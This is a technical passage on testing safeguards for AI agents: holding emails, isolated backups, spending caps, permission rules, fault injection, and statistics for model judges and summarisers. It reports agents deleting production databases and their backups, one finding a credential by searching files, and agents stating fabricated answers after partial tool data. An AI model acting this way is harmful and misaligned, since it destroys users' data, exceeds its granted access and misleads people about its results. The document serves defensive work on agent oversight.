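They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. But the labels are uncertain. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreeing with 75 and choosing a more severe class for 67.

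**Sent messages.** A correction can follow a wrong email but can't stop people from reading the first one. It is safer to hold the message until the rest of the job has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) compared approaches on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed. Relying only on compensating afterwards let 400 through, and restarting from a checkpoint let 200 through. Holding the emails stopped all 500 without blocking any valid ones.

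Holding depends on each tool having the correct label. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 were not held. Holding also doesn't suit jobs where the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

A refund may return the money but not the fees, and it may depend on the recipient's cooperation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of a deposit that no compensating action can return, and argues that in such cases the system owes the user "not a rollback but a decision". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires explicit authorisation for actions that nothing can offset.

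Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure, because people who have read the data still know it. If an agent publishes a password, the password's owner can make it useless by changing it, but there is no similar remedy for a published medical record.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Snapshots and compensation also fail if the same mistake destroys the information they depend on. The deletions that hit Grigorev and PocketOS also made their backups disappear from view, and the script that followed the Windows junctions damaged the project's git history.

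The agent's credentials therefore must not allow it to change or delete backups, even those stored somewhere else. A company can keep backups in a separate account, or give its backup program a credential that can add new copies but can't change or delete old ones. That credential shouldn't be in a file the agent can read, since the PocketOS agent found the credential it used by searching.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that William Baude's lecture notes survived because Claude could not access Dropbox's version history. A synchronised copy alone would not have saved them, because Dropbox also synchronises deletions.

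Backups also have to last longer than it takes to discover damage. If a company deletes its backups after seven days but takes ten days to discover that an agent has damaged its records, every remaining backup contains the damage.

A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or, like the one PocketOS first used, months old. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups recovered only part of the data. A trial restore can reveal these problems before an accident. The trial should use a separate system so that it can't overwrite current work, and somebody should check that recent records are there and that the software runs on the restored data.

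The same trial can test whether the agent can delete the backups. The team creates a disposable database with the usual backup settings, deletes it with the agent's credential, and tries to restore it. This would probably have shown Grigorev and PocketOS that deleting the database would also delete the visible backups.

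## How well each safeguard can be tested

A trial restore is a convincing test because it uses the real backup and the result is easy to check. A spending cap is arithmetic, so a programmer can prove that it holds or test every case. Ledgers and undo software have to work after crashes and lost messages, which a tester can cause on purpose. Summarisers and model judges are language models, so the only way to learn how often they fail is to run them many times and count the failures.

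### Proofs for caps and permission rules

The proof for a spending cap is short. Let B be the cap, rᵢ the amount the harness reserves for call i, and cᵢ what the call actually costs. The harness refuses any call that would push the reservations above B. If no call costs more than its reservation, then

> c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

Refunds don't break this, because after a refund the harness counts the finished call at its actual cost.

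Khan proves a version of this result, assuming that the estimates are never too low, the provider respects the limit on an answer's length and reports usage truthfully, and prices stay the same during the session. The proof covers the design of the cap, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program behaves the same way.

A tester can check the program by running it through every possible order of events. Suppose three sub-agents share a budget, and each one reserves money, makes a call and gets a refund. These nine steps can happen in 1,680 orders, few enough for a computer to try them all with many caps and costs. The program passes if spending plus reservations never exceeds the cap. If the code reads the balance and writes the reservation separately, the tester has to count those as two steps, which raises the number of orders to 34,650. Counting them as one would hide the race between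 sub-agents that the test is meant to find.

Permission rules allow a similar check, because each rule is a logical condition on a request. *AutoCedar* (2026) mentions Zelkova, which analyses cloud permissions with a solver, a program that can check all possible requests at once. A team could use a solver to search for any request in which the agent's credential deletes something labelled "production". The rules pass if the solver shows that no such request exists.

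This result covers requests that nobody thought to try, but it doesn't show that the labels are right or that the service enforces the rules as written. The team should also use the agent's real credential to try to delete a disposable object. At PocketOS, this test would have revealed how much the credential allowed.

Rules that depend on earlier actions are harder to check. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar, a language for permission rules, is stateless, so its decisions don't take earlier actions into account. A rule such as "at most ten deletions" needs software that counts the deletions. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes such software and proves properties of its core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

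One of their examples shows how easily a person could get such rules wrong. An agent is allowed to delete file A once and file B once. The software uses the first permission on a list that fits the action, and the permission for B comes first. Somebody then widens that permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

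Agenra can check whether a change to the rules keeps every sequence of actions that the old rules allowed. Out of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one sent email to two keeps all the old sequences but also allows a duplicate. The proofs assume calls arrive one at a time, the surrounding Python code translates them correctly, and tools do only what they declare. A deletion tool that followed a Windows junction out of its folder would violate the last assumption.

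### Fault injection for ledgers and undo

Fault injection means causing an error deliberately to see whether the system copes. These tests use the scans, payments and checkpoints from earlier examples:

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Failed command | Fill the archive drive after 37 of 40 copies | The ledger lists three copies as pending, and their originals still exist |
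| Lost reply | Let the service make a payment, then discard its reply | The service shows one payment, and the ledger ends up recording it as paid |
| Crash between action and log entry | Kill the harness after the payment but before the ledger entry that confirms it, then restart | The service shows one payment, and the ledger ends up recording it as paid |
| Two agents at once | Let two processes resume the same approved payment, and pause both just before they pay | The service shows one payment |
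| Crash during undo | Kill the undo software after it restores the remote data but before it restores the files, then restart | The files and remote data match the same checkpoint |
| Later edit | Have a person edit a record after the agent does, then undo the agent's change | The agent's change is gone and the person's edit remains |

The tester should count payments in the service's own records, because the test is also checking the ledger. The tester should also crash the harness at more than one point. A harness that writes one ledger entry before a payment and one after it can stop at only a few points, so a program can kill it at each one in turn.

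*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports a study of this kind. Xu replayed 96 stored model responses from 24 constructed cases through software that posted alerts, updated support tickets and changed the status of cases. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and failed writes, and used a separate database to record which actions took effect. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The table compares the full set of safeguards with versions that lacked some of them, using only the trials in which Xu could confirm the result.

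| Outcome | Weaker version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeated after a crash or a repeated request | 117 of 200 (no action ledger or keys) | 0 of 200 |
| Action repeated after a lost or late reply | 66 of 100 (no action ledger or keys) | 0 of 100 |
| Action took effect, but the ledger has no final entry | 170 of 170 (ledger functions removed) | 0 of 170 |
| Recovery without human help | 200 of 300 (ledger functions removed) | 300 of 300 |
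| Unknown after a crash whether the action took effect | 100 of 100 (no check with the service) | 0 of 100 |

The version in the last row kept the ledger and the idempotency keys and never repeated an action. But after a crash it did not query the service, so it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. A test that counted only duplicates would have given this version a perfect score, so the payment tests above also require a correct ledger.

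The service itself prevented some repeats. In the trials where replies were lost or late, all 66 repeated actions were alerts or ticket updates. The other 34 trials involved moving a case to a new status, and the service rejected the second request because the case had already moved.

The safeguards slowed the software, with the full version handling actions at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one. When Xu made the software fail to save its evidence of an action, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved because the software would not mark them as finished without that evidence. The study did not test simultaneous agents or undoing actions. The main comparisons gave the same counts on Windows and Linux, but that adds little evidence because both ran the same software on the same inputs.

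### Adding a live model

Stored responses make a fault test repeatable, but they don't show what an agent would do next. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents through 2,100 tests with injected faults, using real files and databases with known correct answers. The agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

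Agents most often stated a wrong or unsupported answer when a tool silently returned only part of the data. This happened in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. A test suite that includes only visible errors would miss this kind of state loss.

Testers also have to confirm that each fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The partial-data fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. Counting such runs as successes makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

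The timing of contrary evidence can also affect whether a fresh reading of the current state would help. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected false information into 1,191 runs in a simulated shop and airline. In one kind of test, a tool reported that it had changed a flight when the reservation was still the same. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 17 of these, the agent already had the evidence when it first used the information, so another reading might not have helped. In the other 27, the evidence had not yet appeared, and a rule requiring a fresh reading before the first use might have prevented the error.

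*AgentCheck* (2026) tests a safeguard by keeping the task and every tool response the same except for one injected fault, then rerunning the agent with the safeguard added. This is a practical version of the second part of the test for state loss, which is whether the harm would have happened with a correct record. A single rerun isn't enough, because models often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they had 15 models attempt each task five times.

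The same study gave tool calls a 20% chance of failing and found little effect on most models. Rewording the instructions affected many of them more. Random faults may therefore be too easy a test for a strong agent. Testers would probably learn more by placing a fault just before a deletion or payment and trying several wordings of the task. Larger models need such tests too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested 450 combinations of agent software, model, fault condition and task, three times each, and found that the larger of two models did not tolerate faults any better.

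### What zero failures can show

Suppose a safeguard fails in each session with probability p, and the sessions are independent. The chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan a test of damage caused by agents, and concludes that showing a rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs per condition. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact numbers of clean trials as 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

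| Clean trials | Highest risk per session at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one failure in 100 sessions at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 160 | 1.9% | 85% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The first two rows match the sizes of Khan's tests of the enforced cap, which had no overruns in sets of 30 and 160 runs. The last column gives the chance of at least one failure in 100 sessions, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, where p is the risk per session. With a risk of 1.9% per session, that chance is 1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰, or about 85%.

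These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower or zero. But 160 trials without a failure can't rule out a risk that would be unacceptable in daily use. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 100 sessions is below 5%, a team would need about 5,840 trials without a failure. A reported failure rate of 0% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out.

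If one of the 160 trials fails, the limit rises to about 2.9%. A team that then fixes the problem has to start a new count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### Why clean trials can mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of agents often break both assumptions.

A test with too little data may never trigger compaction. Summer Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger it, and benchmarks can have the same problem. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted. When the harness waited until the history reached 380,000 tokens, the other models compacted only 0.7 to 2 times per run on average. At 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times. A tester can force compaction by lowering the threshold, and should report how many compactions each run included.

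**Goals that agents can recover.** Most benchmarks give the agent one fixed goal, no new user instructions, and a folder where its work survives compaction, so it can recover its goal afterward. Changing how often compaction happened barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though their summaries dropped rules. A better test states a rule once in conversation, keeps it out of the files, and scores the agent on whether it obeys the rule.

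Results for one model may also not apply to another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well as before on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

Xu ran 100 trials with lost or late replies without a failure, but they reused only 12 cases. If the trials were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.0%. If every repeat of a case always gives the same result, there are effectively only 12 trials and the limit is 22%. Even that figure assumes that the cases are a random sample of real tasks, but Xu constructed them. Khan's 30 cap trials were nearly identical, so they also count for far fewer than 30. Adding different tasks to a test is usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

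Failures in real use can cluster as well. If a bug makes all 100 sessions fail at 1.9% of companies and none fail elsewhere, a randomly chosen company has a 1.9% chance of at least one failure. If each session instead had an independent 1.9% chance of failing, that figure would be 85%.

**Errors that persist.** Harm often takes several steps. For example, a summary drops a rule, a task gives the agent a reason to break it, and a judge misses the violation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar chain, in which an agent must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task. Suppose each stage is tested ten times and the agent never passes. These results can show that the overall risk stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed.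 State loss is probably closer to the second case, because a rule that a summary drops tends to stay lost.

A new model version can behave differently, so earlier samples no longer show how often the system fails. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a team can often reuse its test tasks and scoring after an update, but needs new evidence about the model's outputs. Some changes are hard to detect. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but outputs also vary between runs of the same model, and one run a day isn't enough to tell which caused the failure.

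Changes to the harness matter just as much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep deleting it at every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it had taken earlier steps. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

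The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff, and stayed in the product for 15 days. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which few tests are likely to include. A tester could test this case in seconds by moving the harness's clock forward and checking what the next few requests contain.

### Sampling summarisers and judges

To test a summariser, a team could collect 299 histories from different tasks, in each of which the user states a single rule in conversation. The harness compacts each history ten times, and then the agent reaches a step where breaking the rule would be the easiest way to continue. The system passes if the agent breaks none of the 299 rules, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate at 1% for tasks of this kind. The team should also check whether each final summary contains the rule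 and run the same tasks without compaction, so that it can tell whether the agent lost the rule or disregarded it.

To test a judge, the team could write 299 unsafe actions based on its own work and pair each with a safe one that looks similar, such as deleting the user's old branch instead of a colleague's. Under a strict standard, the judge would pass only if it blocked every unsafe action and at most three of the safe ones. Without the limit on blocked safe actions, a judge that blocked everything would pass.

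Current judges would probably fail this test, since the lowest miss rate reported for Claude Code's auto mode is 17%. A judge with that miss rate has only a 0.4% chance of catching all 30 unsafe actions in a sample of that size. A small sample can therefore reveal a poor judge, but it can't show that a good one is safe enough.

The team should score both tests by checking the files and accounts afterwards. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into types of behaviour, the models agreed with a kappa of only 0.58. Agreement rose to 0.91 when they compared each final answer with the known correct one. The researchers also had a model reject answers it thought were made up, but gave it no way to check them. It rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

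### Tests by safeguard

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Best available test | What the test leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Overspending and costly loops | Proof of the arithmetic, and a run through every order of events | That cost estimates and reported usage are right, and that all spending passes through the cap |
| Permission rules | Deleting or changing the wrong thing | Solver search over all requests, and an attempt with the real credential | That labels are right, and that a permitted deletion is the intended one |
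| Limits on steps and deletions | Loops and mass deletions | Every count around the limit, and a script that deletes many files in one call | That the agent has no uncounted way to act |
| Action ledger with idempotency keys | Repeated actions | Lost replies, a crash at every point, and two processes at once | How services that ignore keys behave, and faults nobody injected |
| Fresh reading before an action | Acting on outdated facts | A change to the target between the reading and the action | That the reading covers every fact the decision depends on |
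| Summariser | Forgotten instructions | A sample of different tasks with forced compaction | Any failure rate below about 3/n, and behaviour after an update |
| Model judge | Harmful actions that fixed rules miss | A sample of matched safe and unsafe actions | Any miss rate below about 3/n, and performance on other kinds of task |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that a person could recognise | Dangerous requests planted among ordinary ones | Attention during real work, and mistakes the person shares with the agent |
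| Snapshots and undo | Lasting damage to files and data | A crash during the restore, and a later edit by somebody else | Recovery of effects outside the snapshot, such as sent emails |
| Backups | Loss of live data | Deletion of a disposable database with the agent's credential, followed by a restore | That later backups will work, and that somebody will notice damage before they expire |
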